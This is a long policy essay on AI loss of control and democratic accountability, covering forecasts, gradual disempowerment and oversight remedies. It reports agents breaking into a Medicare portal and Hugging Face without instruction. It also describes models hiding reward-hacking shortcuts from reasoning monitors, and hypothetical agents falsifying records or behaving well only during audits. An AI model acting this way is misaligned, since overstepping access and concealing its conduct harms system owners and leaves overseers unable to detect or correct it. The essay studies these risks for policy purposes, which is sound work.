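Other researchers have also forecast short timelines. On 25 November, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "minimal AGI" (artificial general intelligence) before 2028 at over 50 percent, with a provisional estimate of 65 percent, according to the news site Digg. By "minimal AGI" he means roughly AI that can do the mental tasks people typically can. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano considers an AI takeover possible within six to twelve months and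 has called for a pause.

A survey from earlier in the year gives a very different date. In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute questioned a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at prediction), and their median date for AGI was 2050 (Lee, 2026, *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, "Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?").

| Who | When | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
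| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI replaces the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35 to 65% chance before 2028 |
| Legg | November 2026 | AI does the mental tasks people typically can | 65% chance before 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's panel | April and May 2026 | AI beats the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost | Median of 2050 |

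Forecasters often seem to disagree because they define AGI differently, and some don't define it at all. Lee complains that this year's *State of AI Report* simply predicts "AGI 2027". But the gap between Lifland's group and the panel mostly reflects different expectations about the future. AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks would also meet the panel's definition, unless it were very expensive.

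The record of the past 18 months is some evidence against the panel. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most, and that experts had underestimated it too. AI company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, since what they promised in six months tended to take six to 18 months. The panel also answered before the summer's incidents and METR's study of Anthropic.

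The AI Futures Project has erred in the other direction. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that AI had advanced at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, and they later raised the estimate to about 75 percent. So 2027 may well be too early, but a government would be unwise to plan on having until 2050.

These are mostly forecasts of what AI will be able to do, and people could build very capable AI without losing control of it. Lifland and colleagues fear losing control because they think companies are not on track to align AI that can do its own research.

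### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They expect AI to change society as much as electricity or the internet did, and they call those technologies normal too. They object to treating AI like a separate species.

Their argument depends on the difference between inventing something and using it widely. After a laboratory announces a model that can assess disability claims, someone still has to turn it into a product, and agencies then have to rewrite their procedures and get their lawyers' approval. Narayanan says in his slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, that the most important effects will unfold "over decades". If so, people will find many faults while few organisations depend on the system, and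 can fix them before its use spreads further.

Ordinary software has not always left that much time. Robodebt expanded quickly, and the government took years to stop it. An agency that expects a system to save money can be quick to adopt it and slow to correct it.

Kapoor and Narayanan also limit the argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They explain that slow adoption restrains AI's effects on jobs and the economy but not deliberate misuse, because an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to change. Much the same applies to agents that escape from a test, as when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face before any customer had adopted them.

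For misuse, Kapoor and Narayanan rely instead on resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They point out that automated tools have been "superhuman" at finding security flaws for years, and that defenders learned to use them. They admit that earlier shifts like this were painful, and that for a time 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. They also doubt that governments could keep dangerous AI capabilities rare for more than a few months, because rivals catch up so quickly. The two sides disagree partly about what is achievable. Resilience is a good answer to an attack that society can survive, but people who fear a permanent loss of control think society may never recover from that loss.

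Since then, Narayanan and Kapoor have taken more account of sudden change without giving up their view. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), published in July, says the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as AI that rapidly improves itself. Narayanan takes that possibility seriously but is not very worried about it. After the summer's incidents, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) sought a "middle ground" between security specialists and AI safety researchers. A year earlier, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) had explained why it was hard to find a middle ground between their own view and that of *AI 2027*.

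METR's study of Anthropic is relevant to Narayanan's condition. If AI is already speeding up AI research as much as METR estimates, the break he describes may have begun. But METR also found in its tests that models were poor at designing useful evaluations, which is part of what AI researchers do. Kapoor said this did not surprise him.

### Could people step in before it was too late?

Swoboda and colleagues examined three popular arguments against worrying about existential risk from AI. One is that the worry distracts from present harms, a claim they found largely unsupported. Another is that AI is dangerous only when combined with human failings such as greed, carelessness or malice. If so, governments could work on those failings, which they have good reason to do anyway, and would have little need to study superintelligence.

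Swoboda and colleagues accept that reducing human failings would prevent many harms. OpenAI's incidents fit this well, because staff lowered safeguards and left warnings unread. But the claim becomes trivial if every disaster, traced back far enough, counts as human failure. Companies also can't tell which kinds of carelessness matter most without studying the disasters each might cause.

The third argument is that people would have many chances to step in. They would first have to decide to build a superintelligence, and the psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer is "don't build one". They would then have to give it resources and access to weapons, and even after that they could switch it off.

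Swoboda and colleagues think later chances to stop a superintelligence are worth little, because it could acquire money, hack into weapons systems and copy itself before anyone switched it off. But they define superintelligence as far better than people in virtually all domains, which largely assumes that it would win. A real system might be brilliant at planning and still depend for years on people to make its chips and run its power stations.

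They are more hopeful that people could decide not to build it, but people would have to recognise the danger in time and competitors would have to agree to stop. They note that no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023. One of the paper's authors works for that institute, which may help explain their sympathy for the idea.

OpenAI has since paused its own training twice, but only after its agents had already broken into or probed other people's systems.

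## Can one loss lead to the other?

Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, without being told to. The Australian government learned of this only in September, from an email that OpenAI sent to an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The company's long silence added a failure of accountability to the original failure of control.

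### The Medicare breach

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, without the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found a way to make the server of a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, carry out instructions without a password. It retrieved public and non-public data and read parts of the server's program files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information.

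The news took about three months to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, following a review of billions of training and test runs. The company emailed Services Australia 29 days later. Services Australia noticed the email after a day and a half, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after OpenAI sent it.

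For up to 54 days, OpenAI did not know what its agent had done. This was a failure of control, because a company can't correct behaviour it hasn't noticed. For the next 29 days it did know, and no technical problem prevented it from disclosing the incident. The government was largely responsible for the last nine days. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department (PM&C), calls the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate". It also finds that the government had tested its procedures well against malicious attacks but had not designed them for an incident like this one.

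Either failure could have happened without the other. OpenAI's agent would still have broken in if the company had called the Australian government that morning. If the portal had been secure, the agent would have failed there too, and Australians might never have heard that it had tried.

But each failure made the other worse. Services Australia could not repair a flaw it did not know about, so anyone else who found the flaw could also get into the portal. Because OpenAI's monitoring missed the break-in, the company could not report it for weeks.

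OpenAI has since answered for some of this. On 28 September it apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), admitting that it should have handled its response better. Eight days later, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, spoke at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney, from which Sam Altman was absent (Pearlman, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). OpenAI has explained itself, a committee has questioned it and a review has passed judgement, but no penalty has followed. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese did not answer directly when reporters asked whether OpenAI had avoided criminal charges because it had not technically broken the law. His government now plans a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report such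 incidents quickly.

### How control and accountability come apart

The Medicare breach combined both failures, but other cases involve only one of them or neither.

| | Someone answered for it | Nobody answered for it at the time |
|---|---|---|
| **People controlled the system** | AI model that looked for fraud by Australian health providers, 2024 to 2025 | Robodebt, 2015 to 2019 |
| **People did not control the system** | Attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | Medicare breach, June to September 2026 |

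Australia's health department used the fraud model from July 2024 to December 2025 to look for doctors and other providers who claimed money wrongly. ANAO, the national audit office, then examined how the department had used it. The audit gave an outside body the chance to ask whether the model worked well, though it does not prove that it did. In the opposite case, Robodebt, officials could have stopped the scheme on any day of those four years, but nobody with the power to make them stop it used that power.

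The attack on Hugging Face fits its place in the table least well. OpenAI announced it on its website, as SBS's *'Literally terrifying'* reports, and let METR investigate. But OpenAI chose to do both, and METR could not have fined it. Accountability that depends on a company's goodwill is weak, though Australia got less than that that summer.

A case's position in the table can also change. The Medicare breach moved towards the left-hand column in September, once officials and the public could ask questions. More worryingly, a society with one of these failures could develop the other, for example because nobody can make a company fix a model that has started to misbehave. Several researchers have tried to explain how that could happen, starting from different ideas of control.

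### Control as getting what people set out to get

*Reframing AI Loss of Control*, by Ze Shen Chin and colleagues, defines control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and then reliably achieve them. This definition starts from what people want to do, while most definitions of loss of control concern control of an AI system. Power over things is not enough to meet it, since a farmer with a great harvest who cannot cook, to use the paper's example, will still go hungry.

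They give four requirements for being in control. Suppose parliament wants the imaginary benefits agency to pay every eligible disabled claimant within 30 days.

Parliament must be able to set that goal and change it later. It loses some of this ability if the agency has signed a ten-year contract that fixes how the software ranks claims. Parliament also needs a working control loop, in which someone monitors what is happening, decides what to do and intervenes. If the only figures on late payments arrive 18 months later, the loop is too slow to help this year's claimants.

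The third requirement, requisite variety, is a term from cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. It means having enough capacity to deal with the obstacles that arise. The fifty reviewers in the earlier fraud example, with less than eight minutes for each flag, did not have it. Finally, the parts of the system must have compatible goals. A supplier that earns a bonus for every refused claim is working against parliament even if its software does exactly what the contract requires.

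All four can fail with software much simpler than today's. In Robodebt, officials pursued savings while the law entitled people to correct payments, and the government did not act on tribunal rulings that showed something was wrong. Chin and colleagues accept this implication, writing that loss-of-control scenarios, as they define them, "have existed for a long time".

On this account, accountability is part of how a society keeps control. When a parliamentary committee questions a director and forces her to change course, it detects problems and intervenes on the public's behalf. In Robodebt, the public temporarily lost control of officials who had full control of their software. The table above covers only control of the software, and Robodebt could belong in a different row if the table covered whether voters could get what the law promised them.

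This makes the definition useful, but it may also make it too broad. A government that misses its housing target because timber prices rise has failed to achieve a plausible goal, but few people would call that a loss of control in the sense that frightens AI researchers. If the term covers missed housing targets as well as superintelligence, a minister learns very little from being told that control is at risk.

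Chin and colleagues partly avoid this by treating control as a matter of degree. It depends on who is supposed to have it and at what level, and losing it at a low level need not mean losing it higher up. Robodebt was a low-level loss because Australia's courts and elections still worked. Recovery would be much harder if those institutions failed too. Their four requirements seem better suited to diagnosing what has gone wrong than to ranking dangers, because this broader definition leaves out whether people have a clear way to regain control.

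### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how the higher-level institutions might fail. It argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state simply because AI becomes a cheaper or better way to do what people now do. This argument does not assume a sudden jump in AI's abilities or any plan by AI systems to take power.

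People keep these systems working in their interests explicitly when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also do so implicitly, because businesses need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. Kulveit and colleagues think much of people's influence comes from being needed in this way, and that this is easy to overlook because people have always been needed.

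The economy is their most detailed case. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have made up around 60 percent of national output for more than a century, and consumer spending accounts for around 70 percent. Companies make what people want mainly because people have money to spend, which they get mainly by working for companies. If AI does most of the work, by default that money no longer goes to workers. A company that kept a person in charge of every decision would be slower than its competitors and might go out of business. Young people would also have less reason to spend years learning a skill that AI is about to make cheap, which would make them even easier to replace.

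People can lose economic influence even as they grow richer. Suppose households now spend $70 of every $100 the economy produces. If AI makes the economy ten times larger while their share falls to 10 percent, they will spend $100 of every $1,000. They will be more than 40 percent richer but will decide what happens to only a tenth of the economy's output, down from 70 percent. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In the worse version, absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some people cannot afford necessities, even though the economy is very wealthy.

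People have so far written the songs, told the stories and kept each other company. If AI does most of this, whatever spreads best will shape culture, even if it spreads by exploiting human weaknesses. People might come to prefer the companionship of a system that a company has designed to keep them talking. They would also be forming their opinions of AI with AI's help, which could weaken their resistance to the other changes.

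The argument about the state bears most directly on democratic accountability. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' wages has to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. If most of its revenue came from taxes on AI companies, and AI did the work of its police and clerks, it could ignore the public with much less harm to itself. Elections might continue, but politicians would have less to lose by ignoring what voters say between elections.

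Oil-producing countries offer some evidence for this. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point to research on rentier states, which get more of their revenue from natural resources than from broad taxation and tend to have weaker democratic accountability. The parallel is incomplete, though, because Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so a country's existing institutions probably matter a great deal. Pensioners also complicate the argument, since they do little paid work, yet many democracies treat them well, largely because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that workers support pensions because they expect to need them, and that nobody has tried running a democracy in which almost everyone depends on the state's generosity.

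The economic, political and cultural changes reinforce one another. A company that earns more by replacing people can spend some of the money lobbying against rules that would slow it down. If voters notice and object, they do so in a culture that AI increasingly shapes. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that making each AI system obey its designers is not enough. An obedient system can still take someone's job or help a minister avoid a difficult question.

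"Gradual Disempowerment", by Kulveit and colleagues, gives the fullest account of how lost accountability could become lost control. In this account, officials and companies first stop needing the public, then stop listening to it, and by the time people want to reverse the change they have nothing left to bargain with. The argument rests on reasoning about incentives, and its last steps go well beyond anything that has happened. Kulveit and colleagues also admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. The lack of a plan is alarming if they are right about the process, but it doesn't make them more likely to be right.

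### A collapse that builds up slowly

Writers on existential risk have often assumed that catastrophe would come as a single event. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, describes a true existential catastrophe as the decisive moment of human history. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive hypothesis and contrasts it with an accumulative one, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until another event causes an irreversible collapse.

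Under the accumulative hypothesis, small harms can lead to catastrophe by leaving a society too weak to survive an ordinary shock. Suppose a country can survive any shock smaller than 10 units, and a shock of 3 units occurs every few years. AI-generated propaganda, mass surveillance that destroys trust in government, job losses, and repeated cyberattacks on hospitals and banks each lower that limit by 2 units. The limit is now 2 units, so the next 3-unit shock would be catastrophic, even if it were something the country would once have survived easily, such as a bank failure or an election dispute.

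The units are invented, but they show why people concerned with present harms and people concerned with extinction could be studying the same process. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2023 that Timnit Gebru's concerns were not "existentially serious". On Kasirzadeh's view, the harms Gebru studies could be existentially serious in combination, even if none is on its own. If so, a government that repairs its benefits system also makes a catastrophe slightly less likely. This is similar to the earlier calculation, in which weak accountability raised the probability of losing control.

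The hypothesis is hard to test because nobody can measure how much shock a society can survive, and Kasirzadeh leaves it to others to find the critical thresholds. Without thresholds, almost any harm could count as a step towards collapse, and a society's continued survival would never count as evidence against the hypothesis. The example also assumes that the losses are lasting. Hospitals often improve their security after a cyberattack, so some disruptions may leave a society better able to withstand the next one.

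Kasirzadeh also expects a different ending from the one Kulveit's group expects. Kasirzadeh's path ends in a collapse that everybody would notice. In the milder form of gradual disempowerment, the economy keeps growing and services run smoothly, and people find out how little influence they have only when they try to use it.

### What better-aligned models would not fix

In a working draft, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues look for where AI might weaken democratic institutions. They treat government as a loop, much as the safety engineers did with AI supervision. Citizens send in votes, complaints and appeals, institutions process them, and the results go back to citizens, who can object. The researchers describe seven threats to this loop, including the unauditable authority discussed earlier, and consider whether better alignment would remove each one.

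| Threat | How it weakens democracy | Would better alignment fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Belief homogenisation | Many people rely on similar models, so public debate contains fewer ideas | Partly, but current alignment methods help cause it |
| Belief reinforcement | Personal assistants agree with users, who become less willing to change their minds | Partly, but current alignment methods help cause it |
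| Congested bureaucracy | Agencies receive more letters and appeals than staff can read | No |
| Epistemic flood | People can produce plausible claims faster than others can check them | No |
| Unauditable authority | Courts and auditors cannot establish how a system reached a decision | Partly |
| Normative centralisation | Governments that buy a model also get the values its developer built in | Partly, but current alignment methods help cause it |
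| Power concentration | Institutions need citizens less and AI companies more | No |

Two of these threats come from models trained to please users. Developers train a chatbot partly on which answers people like, so it may learn to agree with a user who is wrong. A chatbot can also be more persuasive when it has information about a person. In one experiment the draft cites, with 900 participants, giving GPT-4 personal details about people raised the odds that they would agree with it by more than 80 percent. If half of them would have agreed anyway, about 64 percent would agree with the personalised version. The experiment measured agreement after a conversation, so it can't show whether people's beliefs harden over years of talking to the same assistant.

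Congested bureaucracy is easier to see in the benefits agency. Suppose a tribunal can hear 5,000 appeals a year and usually receives 4,000. AI assistants then help refused claimants write clear, honest appeals, and the number rises to 12,000. The backlog grows by 7,000 a year, so after three years 21,000 appeals are waiting, more than four years' work for the tribunal. The assistants have done nothing wrong, and making them more honest or obedient would not shorten the queue.

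But AI could also improve accountability by helping people contest decisions they would otherwise have accepted, if there are enough people to hear the appeals. American patients appealed fewer than one in eight refusals by their Medicare insurers, and most of those appeals succeeded. The greater danger is that an overloaded agency responds by making appeals harder, with fees or complicated forms. That would hurt claimants who have little time or money, while a company with lawyers could still appeal.

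An epistemic flood works similarly. In January 2024, a fake recording of President Biden's voice urging people not to vote in the primary reached an estimated 25,000 voters in New Hampshire. It cost very little to produce, but several states had to investigate where it came from. A well-aligned model would refuse to make such a recording, but it would still help thousands of people write plausible arguments about a new law. Some of those arguments would be mistaken, and journalists would have to check them.

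Power concentration is similar to the political part of gradual disempowerment. It is also the threat that alignment might worsen most, because a perfectly obedient AI workforce would let its owners do without people who might object. A clerk can refuse an unlawful order or tell a newspaper about it, and officials who plan to break the law have to worry that one will.

Loss of democratic accountability can lead to loss of control by weakening the institutions that oversee AI companies. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that making models safe requires working institutions to decide what "safe" means and hold developers to it. Regulators that are overwhelmed or depend on the companies they regulate will do this badly. The Medicare breach is a small example. Australia had no regulator that could penalise a company for reporting such an incident late, and its government had to rely on what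 OpenAI chose to disclose and when.

That is one case, and the evidence for all seven threats together is uneven. Guzman Piedrahita's group says all seven are already visible to some degree, but that standard is easy to meet, and several of the examples predate powerful AI. For example, activists did not need a language model to swamp election offices in places such as Maricopa County, Arizona, with records requests after the 2020 election.

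### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) raises a sociological objection to these accounts. He criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group for describing a society that slides towards disaster "without meaningful opposition". He argues that they rely on feedback that makes the danger grow and leave out feedback that would slow it, such as strikes, lawsuits, new political parties and changes in government policy.

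Workers have resisted new technology many times. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike partly to win rules on the use of AI. Jedlička thinks future resistance could be stronger, because many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled and may be better at organising. He can also imagine a lasting conflict between people whose jobs depend on AI and people who have lost their jobs to it.

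He also doubts that every country would follow the same path. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and China's government controls companies and public debate more tightly. AI might therefore spread at different speeds and have different effects in different places, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe a global and permanent disempowerment.

He uses "social singularity" to mean a break in how society behaves because people expect very powerful AI, before anyone has built it. If enough people believe that AI is about to take over, they may elect governments that stop it, helping to make the prediction false. The break could also be violent or strengthen whoever is already in power.

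The gradual accounts do contain little conflict, and it is fair to criticise them for that, but the criticism does not refute them. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice the change and organise against it. They conclude that people might not manage to, because each weakened institution makes the others harder to defend. Resistance can also fail. Jedlička admits that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and British factories kept their machines. He warns against assuming that societies will always correct themselves because they have so far, and accepts that disempowerment might continue for a long time before a sudden revolt. He doesn't specify when resistance would succeed, so his account is no easier to test than the ones he criticises.

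Australia's response to the Medicare breach is some evidence for his view. Within two months of OpenAI's email, parliament had questioned the company and the government had accepted all 18 recommendations of its review, including one to consider a new offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model. But the promised legislation is not due until 2027. The case was also fairly easy, since the company responsible was foreign and Australian hospitals did not depend on the agent that broke in. Europe's postponement of its rules for high-risk systems is some evidence against his view, because businesses that wanted to use AI mostly got the delay they asked for.

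A single correction can't settle the argument, because Kulveit and colleagues expect people to become less able to correct mistakes as AI takes over their roles. A trend over several years would be better evidence. A steady fall in labour's share of national income as companies adopted AI would support the economic part of their account, because that share stayed stable through a century of other machines. Evidence for the political part would be that governments became less responsive to voters as they came to rely on taxing AI companies. A falling labour share alone would not be enough to support the whole account, since people might keep their political power and vote themselves a share of the profits.

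Comparing countries would be the clearest test of the two views. Kulveit and colleagues think that those who resist replacing people will eventually lose out to those who don't, so countries that protect human workers and officials should fall behind or drop those protections. Jedlička expects differences between countries to last. If some countries restricted AI in public decisions for ten years, stayed reasonably prosperous and kept their voters' influence, it would seem much less likely that competition forces gradual disempowerment on everyone.

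Researchers could also record what happens when the public objects to a system that an organisation has come to depend on. Welfare agencies have been slow to correct faulty software when doing so costs them money, even when a clerk could have replaced it. Jedlička's confidence in resistance will look justified if agencies continue to withdraw faulty systems as those systems take over more of their work, but not if they increasingly reply that they no longer have anyone who could do the work by hand.

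## Which remedies serve both concerns, and where do they conflict?

An agency can withdraw a faulty AI system only if somebody notices the fault, has the authority to stop the system and can do its work another way. These conditions apply whether a model wrongly refuses claimants or an AI agent hides its mistakes, so several measures help against both problems, though not equally. Some of the strongest protections against either loss of human control or loss of democratic accountability make the other more likely.

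### Finding out what a system did

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recommend decision records for AI in government. Each record stores the information a system received, the model version, the output, and what a person did next. A tribunal can use one to establish that a claimant lost points for moving house, and an engineer can use one to find the day an agent began keeping doubtful cases out of an audit. The record won't show why the model gave house moves so much weight, and it is worthless if the agent can edit it. Somebody also has to read it, and the logs of OpenAI's agents contained plain warnings for months before anyone acted on them.

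Independent auditors can look for faults that an agency would prefer not to find. Suppose the imaginary benefits agency wrongly refuses 2 percent of its 200,000 claims a year, and an auditor checks 500 claims at random. She should find about ten errors, and the chance of finding none is less than 1 in 20,000. Suppose instead that an AI agent falsifies 20 claims a year. The same audit has only a 5 percent chance of including any of them. For a 95 percent chance, she would need to check nearly 28,000.

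Random audits are therefore much better at catching the common errors behind concerns about accountability than the rare deceptions behind concerns about control. An agent that recognises an audit might also behave well until the audit ends. To catch rare deceptions, auditors would have to search for suspicious patterns or set traps for the agent, which takes more skill and better access to the system. OpenAI supports two California bills, SB 813 on independent safety assessments and AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors.

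Incident reports pass news of a failure to people who can repair the damage. New York's RAISE Act will give frontier developers 72 hours to report. If OpenAI had warned Australia that quickly after recording the Medicare breach, Services Australia could have learned of the hole in its portal nearly four weeks sooner. A reporting duty would not have shortened the 54 days that passed before OpenAI noticed the break-in.

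Governments could apply the same idea to ordinary decisions. For example, a law could require the benefits agency to notify parliament whenever a tribunal overturns 50 of its decisions for the same reason. In Australia, such a rule might have alerted parliament to Robodebt's income averaging years before the scheme ended.

Employees often know about a problem before any auditor does. Whistleblower protection lets a caseworker or an engineer tell an overseer where to look without losing her job, but it doesn't oblige the overseer to act. It also helps less when staff don't understand the model.

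### When a model learns to keep quiet

Interpretability researchers try to find out what happens inside a model. If they fully succeeded, an engineer could check a model for hidden aims, and a court could check whether a claimant's postcode decided their claim. Current methods can't certify the answer to either question. For now, developers rely on models' written reasoning, and Google has published a clear example of how training can make that reasoning less reliable.

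Reward hacking is when a model takes a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task properly. During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent at the start of the run to 36.4 percent by the end, according to Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

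The model's work didn't become more honest either. Signs of shortcuts in its answers rose by 26 percent, while mentions of shortcuts in its reasoning fell by 61 percent. If it had taken 100 shortcuts at the start, it would have left 11 unmentioned. By the end, it would have taken roughly 126 and left 46 unmentioned. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have concluded that the penalty was working.

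Google's engineers compared this with a similar run in which the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, and the model there kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate throughout. That is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to mention fewer shortcuts. Still, it was one small run, and not part of any model that Google released. Even with the penalty, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts, so reading its reasoning was still useful.

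The lesson for engineers is to avoid punishing a model for what it writes in its reasoning, because doing so may remove the warning without stopping the behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google has that policy.

Courts face the same problem with explanations. Suppose a court rules that the benefits agency may not use a claimant's postcode as a reason to refuse her claim. The agency then trains its model until no refusal letter mentions postcodes. The letters now look lawful, but the model may still be using the postcode, and the court has lost its best evidence of that. A judge would do better to make the agency rerun the claims with different postcodes and see whether the decisions change.

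Training can also make a model's reasoning misleading even when nobody penalises the reasoning directly. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* repeats earlier experiments with openly available models. When training included a common penalty for drifting too far from earlier behaviour, the model learned to cheat while its reasoning described a genuine attempt to solve the problem.

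Future models might also write down less of their reasoning, which would leave overseers less to read. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra would use "recurrent depth", a technique that works outside the usual step-by-step reasoning.

### A switch that somebody has tested

An overseer who finds something wrong needs a way to stop the AI. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every job in which the company's research models produce output, including during training and testing. The system can stop the output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI built it to keep working when other systems fail, and to stop the models if it goes down itself.

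The 35 seconds do not include the time it takes to notice a problem and decide what to do. Under the targets OpenAI set in August, an alert could come 30 minutes after the worrying activity, and staff then had another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. In the slowest case, the 35 seconds would make up only about 1 percent of the delay. Stopping a model also can't undo a break-in, and Control Room can't reach a copy running on someone else's computers.

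At the benefits agency, the harder problem is managing without the agent once it stops. The agency could test whether it can cope by switching the agent off for one week a year and having caseworkers decide claims by hand. The test would also give auditors a fresh set of human decisions to compare with the agent's. However, claimants would wait longer that week, and the agency would have to keep paying people with the necessary skills.

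### Secrecy and public disclosure

Records and test results help only the people who can see them. At an international summit in Seoul in 2024, Google promised to publish its models' capabilities and limitations and how it assessed their risks. Fortune (2025) reported in April 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro was missing its model card, the document that normally contains this information. Google replied that it had tested the model before release, but that didn't explain why the public couldn't see the results. By October 2026, the company's safety report for Gemini 4 Argon ran to more than 90 pages and included a long chapter on loss of control.

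People who worry about security have a good argument against publishing everything. A report that explains how testers got a model to break into a bank's network could help a criminal do the same. If Services Australia had announced the flaw in its portal before fixing it, others could have exploited it.

People who worry about accountability can reply that almost any organisation can find a security reason for hiding an embarrassing fact. Laws often make this easier. Bogiatzis-Gibbons, in *Beyond Individual Accountability*, points out that European and Brazilian data protection laws contain exceptions for national security and criminal prosecution. In these areas, a government's use of AI can do great harm to a person who never learns of it.

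One compromise is to let officials inspect what the public can't see. According to CIO Dive, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to provide technical documentation for EU officials to review. This arrangement suits information about how to attack a system, because officials can act on it without sharing it with anyone else.

It does much less for the woman whose benefit claim the agency refused. She needs to know what counted against her, and telling an official in another city doesn't help her. Agencies should therefore have to publish the rules that affect people's claims, even when they keep security details confidential. The agency may fairly object that fraudsters would exploit a few of those rules. It could show those few to a tribunal in private, but the tribunal should decide which rules can be withheld from the public.

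### Central control of computing power

In May 2023, Sam Altman suggested to a US Senate committee that the government create an agency to license the most powerful AI models and withdraw licences from companies that broke its safety standards. Computing power is an obvious place to apply such a system because training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips. Only a few companies can make these chips, and the data centres that house them are hard to hide.

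People who fear loss of control mainly value a government's ability to act before a dangerous model exists. Once a developer has published a model's parameters, anyone can copy them, and no court order will recover every copy. If twenty companies can train such a model, safety depends on the most careless one.

Opponents fear that a licensing agency would concentrate power in large companies and the government. The largest companies can afford the lawyers and the tests, so licensing might protect them from smaller rivals. Bogiatzis-Gibbons notes that training large language models already favours a market with a few dominant firms. A government could also refuse a licence to a company that had criticised it. If only three companies are licensed to build advanced AI, every public agency that wants to use it will depend on one of them.

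Supporters of licensing answer that a high threshold, such as the 10²⁶ operations in California's law, would exempt nearly every developer. Opponents can reply that a threshold is easy to lower later, and that it won't cover dangerous models if developers learn to train them with less computing power.

Parliament could reduce the danger of abuse by listing the grounds for refusing a licence, allowing appeals to the courts, and requiring licensed companies to give outside researchers access to their models. None of this would make the market less concentrated. The case for licensing is probably strong for the few largest training runs and weak for everything else. No scheme based on computing power would have required a licence for Robodebt or MiDAS.

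### Speed and deliberation

The two concerns conflict over speed. An AI agent that has broken into a hospital's computers has to be stopped faster than a public consultation allows, but a parliament needs time to hear from the people a decision affects. People who give up that chance to be heard during an emergency don't always get it back.

In 2026 the American government acted quickly on AI without agreed procedures. President Trump asked AI companies to submit advanced models voluntarily for a 30-day review before release, but political infighting stalled the official rules for testing them. Meanwhile, the commerce department imposed bans on Anthropic, and the White House pressured OpenAI directly. Brad Carson, who leads a campaign group that favours AI safety, accepted that a government may recall a dangerous product, but called this approach opaque and "possibly lawless".

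A defender of the government could say that officials who believe a model is dangerous shouldn't have to wait for a committee to finish its work. But a company can't prepare for a test it doesn't know, and the public can't tell whether officials acted for safety reasons or to punish a firm they disliked.

The two sides can partly agree if stopping a system is quick and restarting it is slow. A small group could halt a model at once, but the order would expire after, say, 14 days unless a court confirmed it. Before the model runs again, the people who stopped it would have to publish their reasons and hear from those affected. Officials could still misuse this power, but only for two weeks at a time.

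Halting a system works badly when people depend on it. If a minister halts an agent that pays 200,000 disabled people, some of them won't eat properly that week. The agency would need a way to stop only the harmful part, for example by suspending refusals and debt collection while payments continue. That would have been easy with Robodebt. The government could have paused debt collection the first time a tribunal rejected income averaging, and the only risk was collecting some money later.

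### Whose rules should a government's model follow?

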